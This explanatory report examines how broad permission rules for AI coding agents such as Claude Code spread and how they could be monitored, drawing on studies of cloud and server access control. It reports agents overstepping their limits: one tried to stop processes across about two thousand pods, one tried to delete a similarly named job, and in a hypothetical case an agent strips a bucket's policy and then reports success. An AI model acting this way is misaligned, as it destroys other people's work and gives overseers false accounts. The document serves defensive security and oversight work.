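People also copy settings from templates. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) and *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) print the same guide to configuring Claude Code, including a settings file that allows every shell command, turns on the sandbox, and denies web tools and access to places where keys are commonly stored. The two papers may come from overlapping groups, so they show that researchers reuse templates but don't necessarily show that this one has spread to unrelated groups.

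The template is also risky to copy in part. It allows every shell command and turns on a sandbox, which makes that permission much more reasonable. Someone who copies only the list of permissions gets the broad access without the sandbox. The deny rules wouldn't make up for the missing sandbox, since a script could still open a network connection itself.

Skills and plugins can bring permissions with them. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes that when a skill's author has approved tools in advance, the approval applies in every repository that installs the skill. In Claude Code, each approval lasts only briefly, but it takes effect again whenever the skill runs. Such approvals could spread widely, since *Beyond Maliciousness* cites a March 2026 count of 238,180 unique skills across three distribution platforms and GitHub. But most of these skills may not approve any tools, since few of the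 setups that Kapner and colleagues scanned had a skill with broad approval.

Published packages are a less convincing route, at least for permissions. Lakera, a security company, monitored about 46,500 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, and found a personal Claude Code settings file in 428 of them. Developers had published these files by accident, because npm doesn't exclude them by default. Thirty-three of the files contained credentials, which Claude Code had saved as part of commands that the developers approved.

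Installing such a package shouldn't normally loosen anyone's agent settings, because Claude Code reads settings from the folder where a session starts or from the root of the repository, and an installed package usually sits in a subfolder. The package's rules could take effect if someone opened it as a project or copied its settings file. Anyone who downloads the package can try the leaked credentials without doing either.

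Personal settings files on GitHub, like those UpGuard collected, can affect other users because people open repositories as projects. If Git tracks such a file, Claude Code treats it as part of the repository and applies its allow rules once the user trusts the folder. A personal file that someone commits by mistake therefore works much like a shared one.

### Copying or a common cause?

The existence of these routes doesn't show that permissive settings spread along them. Two developers who have never met can have identical rules because Claude Code writes the same rule when each clicks the same option for `npm test`.

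Agents may also write configuration themselves. Baltes and colleagues found that 23.8% of context files, such as CLAUDE.md, first appeared in commits that credit an AI tool. Two projects could have similar files because the same model answered similar requests. Anthropic also publishes starter settings, so two teams' settings may match because both teams started from Anthropic's example.

There is good evidence that people copy written instructions. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of rules files for Cursor, found that 28.7% of lines also appeared word for word in other repositories. Repositories averaged about 50 duplicated lines, but the standard deviation was 164, so a small number of them probably accounted for much of the duplication. Developers reused text from many sources, and duplication was highest for instructions about how the model should behave, which fit almost any project.

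*A Deterministic Control Plane* reports that 10.1% of configuration files were exact duplicates of files in other repositories, after an adjustment for forks (copies of a whole repository), and presents this as evidence that agent configuration spreads. However, the percentage covers about 30,581 files, of which 6,145 were agent files and 24,436 were GitHub Actions workflows unrelated to agents. The duplication rate for agent files alone could be much higher or lower.

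It also reports that 75.5% of matching pairs crossed organisational boundaries. A high share is expected, because the 10,008 repositories belonged to 9,357 organisations, and two repositories picked at random would come from different organisations more than 99% of the time. In the other 24.5% of matching pairs, both repositories belonged to the same organisation, which suggests that matches are far more common inside an organisation than chance would produce.

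The pair figures need careful interpretation because a few widely repeated files can dominate them. A file that appears in 100 repositories makes 4,950 pairs. The figures also include forks, and colleagues may have matching files because they use the same tools for the same kind of work.

*SkillCenter* (2026), which describes a large library of skills, shows that closer inspection can sometimes distinguish between the explanations. It reports 45 entries in one marketplace that repeated another skill word for word, and copies elsewhere with a new name, a different licence or a translated description. But three pairs of skills based on scientific papers only looked like copies. They shared a structure because the same scaffold had produced them.

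Permission rules would need a similar comparison:

| Evidence | Points to copying | Points to a common cause |
| :- | :- | :- |
| What matches | A long list in the same order, or a path from someone else's computer | One or two rules that the tool commonly suggests |
| Timing | One team has the list first, and others follow after contact with it | Unconnected teams adopt the rule after the same release |
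| Connections | Shared contributors, or a common template | None needed |
| After the tool changes its suggestion | The old form keeps appearing in new files | New files switch to the new form |

The last of these may already be usable. The click that haddley described in January produced a rule ending in `:*`. Claude Code's prompt now writes a rule ending in a space and an asterisk, which means the same thing. If the old form appears in a file created this month, somebody probably typed it or copied it from an older source.

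The *AgentTorrent* dataset has much of the data needed to trace how permissions spread between projects through committed files. It includes each file's contents, creation date, and first and last commits, so a researcher could find matching lists of permissions, see which came first and check whether the same person had worked on both projects. It has little information about private repositories or personal files, most of which never reach GitHub. Some of its dates are also too early, because it traces renamed files back through their earlier names.

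An organisation could do the same with its own repositories and add what it knows about who moved between teams. The agent developer could also record whether each rule was clicked, typed, or came from a plugin or a shared file, and could suggest narrower rules to a randomly chosen half of organisations. If that half ended up with narrower rules than the rest, the suggestion was a cause. If broad rules still reached that half in shared files, copying was also spreading them.

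For now, a common cause is a simpler explanation than copying for rules that people save from prompts, because the tool supplies the wording and the file stays on one machine. Copying is more likely for long committed files and for skills. None of these studies measured how often a permissive setting passes from one team to another.

### Why it matters for twenty teams

Suppose an organisation has 20 teams, and each independently has a 5% chance of choosing a dangerous setting. The chance that all 20 avoid it is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one team chooses it is about 64%.

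Now suppose all 20 teams copy one template, which has the same 5% chance of containing the setting. The chance that anyone is exposed falls to 5%, but if the template contains the setting, all 20 teams are exposed at once. The average number of exposed teams is one in both cases.

Real organisations fall somewhere in between. If ten teams copy the template and the other ten choose for themselves, there are 11 separate choices, and the chance of at least one dangerous setting is 43%. Even teams that choose for themselves aren't fully independent if the tool suggests the same rule to all of them. The 5% is only an illustration. With the 2.5% that Kapner and colleagues found for broad execution grants in published setups, the chance across 20 independent teams would be 40%.

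Which case is worse depends on what the teams share. If each team has its own credentials and systems, one team's bad setting mostly endangers that team, so independent choices tend to cause small, separate accidents. A shared template can cause a large one, because a prompt injection that works against one team's agent may work against all 20.

If the teams share a production key, one bad setting is enough to expose it. The chance that some agent can misuse the key is then 64% if the teams choose their settings independently, compared with 5% if they use a common template. Such an agent could reach the other 19 teams' systems, however careful those teams are.

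Shared infrastructure has the same effect even when teams use separate keys. In one session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units that run programs on a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. In another case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

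A security team can review one shared template more carefully than 20 separate files. If review cut the chance of a dangerous setting from 5% to 1%, every team that used the template would benefit. But an ordinary copy has no link to its source, so if someone finds a mistake after 20 teams have copied the template, correcting the original doesn't fix their copies.

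## What do studies of misconfigured systems and cloud permissions show?

Coding agents are too new for anyone to have tracked their permissions for years, but system administrators have long faced similar decisions about access. When a colleague can't open a file they need, the administrator has to give that person access without giving it to everyone else.

### How administrators fix an access-denied error

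*How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (Xu and colleagues, 2017) found that administrators often change settings by trial and error until the complaint goes away. Its cases came from online forums and mailing lists. *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou) reports that in 38.1% of those cases, the fix granted too much access and created a security weakness. Many of these fixes turned off a whole layer of protection, which opened the file or page to everybody.

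The rate in ordinary work could be lower, because people tend to post the problems they can't solve, and harder problems probably lead to more bad fixes. But it could also be higher, because an administrator who turns off the protection straight away has no reason to ask a forum for help, so the sample misses some of the worst fixes.

Xu and colleagues put much of the blame on error messages that don't explain the refusal. Shen and colleagues looked for this problem in the code of five widely used server programs. Depending on the program, between 14% and 65% of the places in the code that could refuse access logged nothing by default. Many of the existing messages left out who made the request, what they tried to do or which file they tried to reach.

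In one real case, a user couldn't download a video from a file server because the video's name matched a pattern in a list of forbidden file names. The administrator could have fixed this by changing one entry, but the log showed only the file's name and "Permission Denied". So the administrator guessed at several fixes, some of which opened the server to other people.

The researchers built a tool that adds the missing details to log messages and tested it with 32 administrators on six real problems. Administrators who saw the original messages made 27 insecure fixes, while those who saw the improved messages made one. The improved messages also cut diagnosis time by 64% on average.

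In *Multiview*, the same researchers, Shen, Shan and Zhou, tested a second tool, which lists several possible fixes and shows what access each would grant. They gave five problems to 11 professionals and 9 graduate students. Each participant had the tool's report for two or three of the problems, assigned at random, and a security expert judged the results. Of the fixes made without the report, 44% were insecure, compared with 2% of those made with it. People also worked 62% faster on average when they had the report.

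Both experiments were small, and the researchers were testing their own tools. Still, the differences are large, and they suggest that people grant too much access partly because they don't know what a narrower fix would be. Haste doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the safer fixes didn't take longer.

The error rate also varied greatly between problems. Shen (2022), in *Automatic Methods to Enhance Server Systems in Access Control Diagnosis*, reports that nobody fixed the easiest problem insecurely, even without the tool, while seven out of ten did on the hardest. An overall figure such as 38% or 44% therefore depends on which problems the researchers chose.

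In one of the harder problems, a student volunteer couldn't open this year's applications to a graduate programme. Four of the ten participants without the report added the student to the admissions officers' group, which could also read sensitive files such as financial records. Two gave access to every student. Two others didn't find the cause and loosened the folder's permissions.

In another problem, the log message did show what was missing. Three participants searched for the message online and copied a forum command that opened the folders to every user on the machine. One participant had the report for the volunteer's problem but ignored its analysis and chose the admissions officers' group.

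All these fixes would have looked successful to the person who asked for help. Shen and colleagues point out that users complain when they have too little access but rarely when they have too much. An administrator who grants too much may therefore not find out until an attacker takes advantage of it.

### What system operators say about their own mistakes

System operators configure and maintain an organisation's computers and networks. Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues (2018) interviewed six of them over online chat for *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations* and used the answers to write a questionnaire. They analysed responses from 221 current and former operators, reached mainly through industry blogs, mailing lists and a conference talk.

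When asked in general terms, 77% of the questionnaire's respondents said they had misconfigured something that mattered for security, but 89% recognised at least one mistake as their own when shown a list of twelve. Asking teams in general terms whether they have loosened an agent's settings would probably also produce an undercount, so a list of particular settings should work better.

The average operator had made 4.3 of the twelve kinds of mistake and had come across 8.4. Operators had most often come across weak or default passwords, late or missing updates, and wrongly assigned permissions.

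Only 31% of the operators surveyed said that one of their own mistakes had led to a security incident. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that most misconfigurations haven't caused an incident yet. This is reasonable even though the survey counted operators rather than mistakes, because the typical operator had made several kinds of mistake and most knew of no incident that resulted. The figure excludes incidents that nobody detected.

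The causes that operators had encountered most often were a mixture of personal and organisational ones:

| Factor behind a misconfiguration | Operators who had encountered it |
| :- | :- |
| Lack of knowledge | 79% |
| One person having sole responsibility | 77% |
| Lack of experience | 76% |
| Too little quality assurance | 73% |
| Unqualified leadership | 39% |
| Financial decisions | 31% |

These figures don't show which factor causes the most mistakes, because an operator who had seen inexperience cause one error counts the same as one who had seen it cause fifty. The factors also overlap, as Dietrich and colleagues recognise, because a second person checking sensitive changes could make up for a new operator's inexperience.

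In the interviews, misconfigurations came to light through an incident, by accident or in an audit. One operator traced a worm on his network to a Windows print server that nobody had updated for years. Another came across files that shouldn't have been there while he was searching a shared drive, and he had also found mistakes during audits. Six interviews are too few to show how common each route is, but an audit is the only one an organisation can schedule.

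Most of the operators (71%) believed their company's security had improved after someone found a misconfiguration, and 53% said an actual incident had a greater effect. Several said their companies had planned changes but never made them, or had made them and later reversed them.

Nearly half of the respondents worked in Germany, and people with a story about a misconfiguration may have been more likely to answer. The survey also dates from the summer of 2017, though the general difficulty has persisted since then. In *Mapping the Cloud*, Hashmi, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected about 251,900 posts on cloud security and privacy, written between 2008 and March 2024, from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other for help. They read a sample of 625 and found trouble with logins and access control in every kind of cloud use they identified. Questions on a help site show what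 people find hard, but not how often they end up with an insecure system.

### How cloud permissions work

A cloud provider rents out storage, computers and other services. Every request to these services comes from an identity, which can be a person, such as an engineer, or a program, such as a nightly backup. A policy lists the actions an identity may take and the resources it may use. A role is a set of permissions that an administrator can give to many identities instead of writing a new policy for each one.

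Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called buckets. In its policies, `s3:GetObject` allows reading a file, `s3:PutObject` allows writing one, and `s3:ListBucket` allows listing what a bucket contains. Amazon refuses a request unless a policy allows it. A policy can use an asterisk as a wildcard, so `s3:*` covers every S3 action.

*Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* (2023) describes the usual standard for writing policies, the principle of least privilege, which gives an identity only the permissions its task requires. Following this principle is slow. *CloudFix* (2025), which proposes using a language model to repair policies, describes administrators writing a policy, testing it, checking the logs to see which requests were denied, and adding permissions one at a time. A common shortcut is to avoid failures by allowing every storage action with `s3:*`,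 then narrow the permissions later.

The shortcut is safe only if an administrator later removes the permissions the program doesn't need. By then the program already works, and removing any permission might break something.

### The gap between permissions granted and permissions used

The most useful measure of this problem is the share of an identity's permissions that it did not use during some period. A role that has 200 permissions and used 10 of them last quarter has an unused share of 95%.

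Suppose a company has 50 buckets and the storage service offers 100 actions, all of which can apply to any bucket. In March, an engineer has to copy some sales reports from one bucket to another. She writes a script and creates a role for it that allows every action (`s3:*`) on every bucket. The script lists the first bucket, reads the reports and writes them to the second bucket. The script finishes that afternoon, but the role remains in place.

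A permission here can mean either an action, such as reading, or an action on a particular bucket. The choice makes a big difference:

| What the role allows | Action–bucket pairs granted | Pairs used | Unused pairs | Unused actions |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| All 100 actions on all 50 buckets | 5,000 | 3 | 99.94% | 97% |
| The three necessary actions on all 50 buckets | 150 | 3 | 98% | 0% |
| The three necessary actions on the two buckets | 6 | 3 | 50% | 0% |
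| Listing and reading the first bucket, writing to the second | 3 | 3 | 0% | 0% |

A report that counted only actions would show no problem in the second row, even though the script could read and overwrite files in 49 buckets it didn't need to read.

The result also changes over time. In April, the role uses none of its permissions, so its unused share is 100% by either count. In June, a colleague finds the role, sees that it works everywhere and uses it for a job that deletes old files. The unused share falls slightly because the role now uses one more action, but the company is worse off because two unrelated jobs now depend on the role, which makes it harder to narrow.

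The measure also treats all permissions alike, so a role with an unused permission to read a bucket's labels looks as excessive as one with an unused permission to delete every customer record. Some permissions also go unused for good reason. A job that restores backups after a disaster may not use its permissions for years, and removing them after 90 days without use would be a mistake.

Calculating the gap for real companies requires their policies and a record of their requests. Outsiders normally can't see these, but the cloud provider can, and so can any security company the customer gives access. A security company that sells tools for removing unused permissions has an interest in finding many of them. Before comparing its average with anyone else's, a reader would need to know how it counted permissions, how long a period it covered, and whether it included roles that nobody uses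 any more.

Academic researchers have mostly measured what outsiders can see, such as storage open to anyone on the internet and the permissions of public projects. These measurements don't capture the gap directly, but they show how far access can spread beyond what a task needs.

### Storage buckets open to the internet

Only the owner can use a new Amazon storage bucket until somebody changes its settings. In *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*, Continella, Polino and colleagues (2018) examined 240,461 buckets and found that in June 2018 anyone could list the files in 11.01% of them, read the files in 8.46% and write to 2.29%.

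Because there is no public directory of buckets, the researchers guessed names from dictionary words and short combinations of letters, looked for buckets that popular websites used, and searched records of internet addresses. They then sent requests to Amazon's servers to check whether each bucket existed and whether strangers could list its contents. To test whether strangers could read the files without opening private ones themselves, the researchers requested only the headers that a server sends before a file.

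Some companies make a bucket public on purpose, for example so that everyone can see the pictures on their website. It's much harder to think of a good reason to let strangers write to a bucket, so the 2.29% that allowed it, or about 5,500 buckets, is the best indication of how many owners had made a mistake. Of 5,196 websites whose home pages loaded material from a bucket, 191 were open to tampering because strangers could change the bucket's contents.

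The BBC reported more than 50 cases in which security experts had already found such buckets and used the open access to leave the owner a warning. For the owners, these discoveries were accidental, much like those in Dietrich and colleagues' interviews.

The scan covered only buckets whose names the researchers could guess or find. *Stratosphere* (2023) improved the guessing by treating bucket names like passwords and learning the patterns people use. It found 2.7 times more public buckets than the 2018 techniques, and 5.8 times more that gave strangers full permission to write and delete.

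These are counts, not rates, so they don't mean that the true share of writable buckets was 5.8 times higher than 2.29%. But the second count grew about twice as much as the first, which suggests that dangerous settings were more common among the public buckets that the older techniques had missed. Perhaps some owners relied on an obscure name for protection. Scans of public agent settings also miss those that are hard to find.

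### Workflows that can change the code they test

A GitHub Actions workflow needs to read a project's code to test it, but it rarely needs to change the code. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, studied 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and found that 99.8% had both read and write access. They classed all of these workflows as over-privileged.

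GitHub gave every workflow write access by default, even those triggered by a comment. The 99.8% therefore reflects that default rather than hundreds of thousands of decisions to grant too much access. Only about 900 workflows had permissions narrower than the default. GitLab, a competing platform, didn't let workflows write to the code in its repositories by default.

The figure is also an upper limit on the excess, because Koishybayev and colleagues reasoned from what this kind of automation generally needs and didn't compare each workflow's permissions with the ones it used. Some workflows do need write access to update a version number or a list of changes in the repository.

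The bucket and workflow studies show that a count of broad permissions is hard to interpret without knowing the default setting. Strangers could write to about one in 44 storage buckets, which were private by default, while nearly all workflows had write access, which was their default. The two kinds of access aren't equally dangerous, because anyone on the internet can reach an open bucket, but an attacker has to get code into a workflow to use its write access.

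Nearly every repository in the study ran at least one plugin written by someone else, and 18% ran a plugin that lacked security updates. Fewer than 2% followed GitHub's advice to identify plugins by a commit hash, a code that refers to one exact version. Kapner and colleagues found that a quarter of the agent setups with MCP configuration had a package with no version. They accepted ordinary version numbers, which are a weaker guarantee than a commit hash, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent setups were more secure.

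*Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) ran several specialised scanners on the same 596 workflows and found large differences in the number and kind of weaknesses they reported, because each scanner defined a weakness differently. A company that changed scanners could therefore see its number of reported problems rise or fall even if its workflows stayed the same.

### What carries over to agents

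Permission prompts and access-denied errors both stop someone's work, and the quickest way past them is often to grant the broadest access. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, better information helped people find a narrower fix. It should also help people respond to agents' permission prompts, and the narrower standing approvals in *Options, Not Clicks* are consistent with this.

An administrator who gets an access-denied error has to work out a fix, perhaps with help from a forum. Claude Code writes the allow rule itself, which is encouraging because Anthropic can make that rule narrower for everyone.

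Prompts are also far more frequent than access-denied errors. An administrator may investigate one error for half an hour, the time participants had for each problem in the *Multiview* experiment. People won't spend that long on a prompt that appears twenty times in a morning. Better wording will therefore probably help less with agents than it did in the experiments, unless there are also fewer prompts.

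The reuse of broad roles applies almost directly to agents. The participants who added a volunteer to the admissions officers' group did so because it was the easiest existing role that worked, though it was too broad. Someone who starts an agent on their own laptop does much the same, because the agent usually inherits that person's access, which was never meant for its task. A senior engineer's agent may then have more access than a junior engineer's, even if both are fixing the same bug.

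Lack of review seems to be a worse problem with coding agents than with system operators. Three quarters of the operators in Dietrich and colleagues' study had seen mistakes that they attributed to one person having sole responsibility, even though configuring systems was their profession. People who use a coding agent are mostly trying to write software, and they save allow rules along the way in personal files that no colleague normally reads.

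The cloud studies also suggest that a broad permission can remain for a long time once it is in place, because nobody complains about it and other work comes to depend on it. Hashmi and colleagues cite a mistake in Toyota's cloud configuration that exposed data about vehicles and customers for more than ten years. Agents haven't existed long enough for an allow rule to be that old, but a settings file has no expiry date, so a rule in it could also last for years.

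### Where the comparison weakens

The script that copied the sales reports used three permissions because its author wrote three kinds of request into it, and it would have used the same three every night for a year. The other 97 permissions were dangerous only if someone changed the script or stole its credentials.

Now suppose the engineer gives the same role to an agent and asks it to get the reports into the second bucket, whose own policy blocks the write. The script would stop with an error. The agent may look for another way to finish the task, and `s3:*` includes permission to change a bucket's policy. It could remove the restriction, copy the reports and say that it had succeeded. This could happen without an attacker or an instruction to change the policy, because the permission, unused since March, was still available and seemed helpful to the agent.

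In a comparable case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to cancel a job and the agent tried to delete one with a similar name. A script that cancelled jobs by their exact number would have failed harmlessly.

Even a small chance of such behaviour adds up. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using a given idle permission in any week. With 97 idle permissions and 52 weeks, the chance that it uses at least one during the year is 1 − 0.9999^5,044, or about 40%, if the chances are independent. Most such uses would probably do no damage. But the unchanged script would never use an idle permission, so the same gap between granted and used permissions is riskier when an agent holds the role.

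Koishybayev and colleagues argue that for automation to be secure, the code a workflow runs should behave consistently from one run to the next once someone has configured the workflow. An agent can't fully meet that condition, because people use agents for tasks whose steps they can't write down in advance.

Ordinary software doesn't always use a fixed set of permissions either, because an unpinned plugin can change what a workflow does. People, like agents, choose their actions, and an engineer may suddenly use a permission that has been unused for a year. An agent's role is therefore more like an employee's than a script's. But an employee is more likely to know that the restriction on the second bucket exists because of a legal dispute, and is less likely to follow instructions hidden in a file.

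This also weakens the usual remedy of removing unused permissions. A few months of logs show fairly well which permissions a script needs, so an administrator can remove the rest with little risk. But an agent that fixed a website in the spring may move a database in the summer. If the administrator has removed every permission it didn't use in the spring, it will repeatedly be denied access during the database work, and somebody will be tempted to restore the wildcard. Giving the agent a separate narrow role for each task avoids the problem but makes more work for whoever creates the roles.

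Logs may also not distinguish the agent from its user. If the agent uses an engineer's credentials, the cloud provider normally records the agent's requests as the engineer's. The engineer's role may then appear well used when the agent needed almost none of its permissions, or the other way round. To measure an agent's permissions gap, an organisation would first have to give the agent its own identity.

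A cloud policy at least has a defined meaning, so software can work out whether it allows an action that another policy refuses. Cloud platforms use this to let an organisation cap what its teams' policies can grant. Permission rules for agents are almost as well defined, but a new version can change their meaning, as it did for `find`.

Written instructions have no such definition. Suppose one team's CLAUDE.md says "Never touch production without asking" and another's says "Be careful with production data". The first leaves unclear whether reading a production log counts as touching production, or whether a morning approval still holds in the afternoon. The second might be stricter in practice, even though it sounds looser, because it could lead the model to avoid the data altogether. The only way to find out which is stricter is to run the agent many times on the same tasks with each file,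 and the answer could change with the next model.

Formal policies also have limits. The scanners reported different weaknesses in the 596 workflows, even though the workflows were in a strict format that every scanner could read.

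## Who notices when a team loosens a setting?

Suppose a developer on a payments team lets Claude Code run any Python program without asking for approval first. For three weeks the agent only runs tests. Then it writes and runs a script to clear out old records, and the script deletes some that customers still need.

Somebody could have noticed the rule in the first week or the deletion in the fourth. Noticing the rule gives the team a chance to narrow it before anything goes wrong. After the deletion, the team can only try to restore the data and work out why nobody reviewed the script. Different people also tend to notice the rule and the deletion. Someone reading settings files may find the rule without knowing what the agent does with it, while a database administrator may see the records disappear without knowing that an agent deleted them.

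### The user and the code reviewer

The developer who clicks "don't ask again" is the first to know about the new rule, but may soon forget it because the rule stops the prompts that would remind them of it.

When a developer loosens a setting, colleagues may never know, because people rarely notice that a permission prompt has stopped appearing. Claude Code reloads its settings files whenever they change, and Anthropic says that edits to permissions apply to sessions already running. If someone adds an allow rule to the shared project file and a colleague downloads it mid-session, in a project the colleague already trusts, the agent can stop asking about something it asked about an hour earlier.

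Users also miss harmful actions when the prompt does appear. In the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt per session showed a dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic reports that auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers refused. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The refusal rate in daily work could be higher or lower, but an organisation shouldn't count on users to catch much.

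A code reviewer, a colleague who reads proposed changes before they become part of the shared project, can catch a permissive rule before it reaches the rest of the team. But the reviewer sees only the shared settings file, not the rules in personal settings files.

Even in the shared file, `Bash(python:*)` is one short line that may be submitted with several hundred lines of new code. A reviewer can't tell from it which keys are on each colleague's laptop. Reviewers also look only at changes, so a rule that is approved once may not be reviewed again. Most of the agent configuration files in the public repositories described earlier had only one commit.

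### What a central security team can record

The security team isn't there when someone clicks a prompt or reviews a commit, so it depends on records. Claude Code can export its activity through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending logs and measurements to a monitoring system. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the organisation has to turn on this export.

Claude Code then logs each decision about whether a tool may run. The entry contains the tool's name, the decision, and whether it came from the configuration, a hook or the user. If the user approved the tool, the entry also shows whether the approval was permanent or temporary. A permanent approval can therefore leave a central record even though the rule itself is on someone's laptop. Elastic, which makes log-search software, lists another entry for changes of permission mode, with the old mode, the new mode and what triggered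 the change.

These entries are better at showing that someone loosened a setting than at showing how far. A permanent approval for the shell could cover `npm test` or every Python program. To find out, the security team would need the settings file, or at least the separate entries that record the details of each tool call.

Permanent approvals are much easier to find in the log than harmful actions. If 200 developers' agents each make 300 tool calls a day, the log grows by 60,000 calls a day. A simple search can pick out the permanent approvals. But a script that deletes customer records looks like any other Python program, and finding it requires knowing which records the team meant to keep.

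Changes to managed settings have their own audit log. According to *Configure server-managed settings (public beta)*, a copy of a page from Anthropic's documentation, each entry includes the type of action, the account and device responsible, and references to the old and new values. An investigator could use this to establish who weakened a central policy and when. But a team that adds an allow rule to its own project file doesn't change the managed settings, so the log won't record it.

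For changes to local files, Claude Code has a hook called ConfigChange, which runs a script when someone edits a settings file during a session. The script can record or block the edit, and the hook can distinguish between user, project, local and policy settings. This is the closest thing to an alert for a loosened setting, but it has gaps. A change made while Claude Code is closed may not trigger it. Anthropic's guide also describes the hook as responding to "an external process or editor", which may exclude the rules that Claude Code itself saves when a user clicks "don't ask again". A security team should test that case before relying on the hook, because clicking is a common way to add a rule.

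The team can also collect settings files from laptops at regular intervals and compare them with the approved baseline. This catches old rules that no hook or log recorded, but it misses temporary changes, such as when a user switches to bypass mode in the morning and switches back before the evening collection.

None of these records establishes that an action was harmful. OpenAI combines two sources to determine that. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's endpoint security software, which watches employees' computers, raises an alert when Codex does something unusual. The alert shows what happened, such as a process starting, a file changing or a program trying to open a network connection, but not why it happened.

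The Codex logs help with that. They can include the user's request, the tools the agent used and their results, the approval decisions, and any connections the network policy allowed or blocked. An AI triage agent analyses the logs for the security team, which can then separate expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from cases that need escalation. In the payments example, the logs could show that the developer asked the agent to clean up old records and never asked it to delete current ones.

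This process's weak point is that it starts with an alert. A Python script that connects to a database looks like ordinary development, so the endpoint software may not raise an alert, and without one nobody has a reason to open the logs. OpenAI doesn't report how many alerts it gets, how often the triage agent is wrong, or how many problems were found some other way.

OpenAI also uses the logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks Codex or prompts for approval. These counts could help a security team anticipate loosened settings, because a team whose agent is blocked fifty times a day will probably want an exception soon.

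### What the agent developer can see

An agent developer can learn about its customers' agents from usage data that the program sends back and from the requests that reach its servers.

Anthropic's *Data usage* describes the usage data as operational measurements, such as speed, reliability and patterns of use, without code or file paths. The OpenTelemetry export is separate and goes to the customer. Claude Code sends usage data by default only when customers connect to Anthropic directly, not through another company's cloud, although since version 2.1.126 a platform that hosts Claude Code can turn it on. Whichever cloud supplies the model, Claude Code also sends a site's hostname to Anthropic to check it against a blocklist before fetching a web page, unless someone has turned off the check.

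Anthropic published the share of users with broad allow rules, so it can evidently count some settings, but that count doesn't show what each rule puts at risk.

The requests to the model show more of what the agent does, because they contain the conversation and the output of each command it has run. A deletion may therefore be visible on the server, but the output looks much the same whether a person approved the command or a saved rule allowed it.

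The developer can look back only as far as its stored records go. Anthropic normally keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days. Some enterprise customers have zero data retention, which means Anthropic doesn't store their prompts and responses after responding, except to comply with the law or combat misuse. If Anthropic flags a session for breaking its usage policy, it may keep that session for up to two years.

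When an agent's model runs on another company's cloud, that company's retention rules apply. AWS's *Data retention* describes a mode in which Amazon doesn't write requests and responses to durable storage or share them with the model's developer. In that mode, the customer's own logs may be the only lasting record of what the agent did. Claude Code keeps transcripts on the user's machine, but only for 30 days by default.

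A developer or host that doesn't store requests can still check each one as it arrives, but can't connect one with another. An agent that reads customer records on Monday and uploads a file on Thursday may look harmless both times. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards.

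For this reason, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention in June 2026 for its most capable class of models, on every platform that offers them. Customers on Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud had to turn retention on to use these models, but the data stays with the cloud provider.

Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. In September, Anthropic announced an alternative in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems analyse the data and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before. Anthropic planned to roll out its system in phases from the autumn. In the meantime, it promised eligible customers zero data retention on two of the models,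 so those customers have neither the 30-day record nor its replacement.

These systems look for serious misuse, such as developing a cyberattack, and for signs of stolen credentials. They could work as intended and still produce no warning about a developer letting an agent run Python, which isn't misuse, or about an accidental deletion, which isn't an attack.

Anthropic has looked for accidental harm in a narrower set of sessions, using only those from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged and that came from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't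 measure how common such harm is in ordinary sessions, because the sample included only flagged ones. The sample also probably includes few large organisations, because Anthropic doesn't train on commercial customers' data by default.

### Researchers, attackers and warnings

Outside researchers can find permissive settings only where someone has published them, such as on GitHub, where UpGuard found some. They may come across a rule months after someone wrote it. But by looking at thousands of projects, they can spot a mistake that seems normal inside each one.

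Attackers can read the same public files, but they have less need to find the setting first, because a prompt injection on a web page can reach many agents at once and may work on whichever are least protected. An attacker may not learn that a setting was permissive until the attack succeeds, and then has good reason to keep quiet about it.

A researcher who wants to help has to reach someone who can fix the problem. The most relevant evidence comes from trials in which researchers warned the owners of insecure websites and networks. Li, Durumeric and colleagues wrote to thousands of network owners about problems such as exposed industrial control systems (*You've Got Vulnerability*, 2016). Detailed messages sent directly to the network's registered contacts worked best, but most recipients did nothing, reminders didn't help, and those who acted often fixed only part of the problem.

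In *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016) found that the main obstacle to getting vulnerable websites fixed was delivering the reports. From a list of more than 44,000 vulnerable sites, they sent 35,832 reports, but recipients opened only 2,064 (5.8%). When an owner read the report, the chance of a fix was about 40%, which implies that about 2% of the reports were both read and followed by a fix. After a month, nearly three quarters of the sites were still vulnerable.

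A later trial had much better results. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2021) studied 4,754 websites with a misconfiguration that broke data protection rules. Among notified owners, 56.6% fixed it, compared with 9.2% of a control group. The fix rate also depended on the sender and the message. A letter from legal researchers about compliance led to a fix in 76.3% of cases, compared with 33.9% for an email from computer scientists about privacy.

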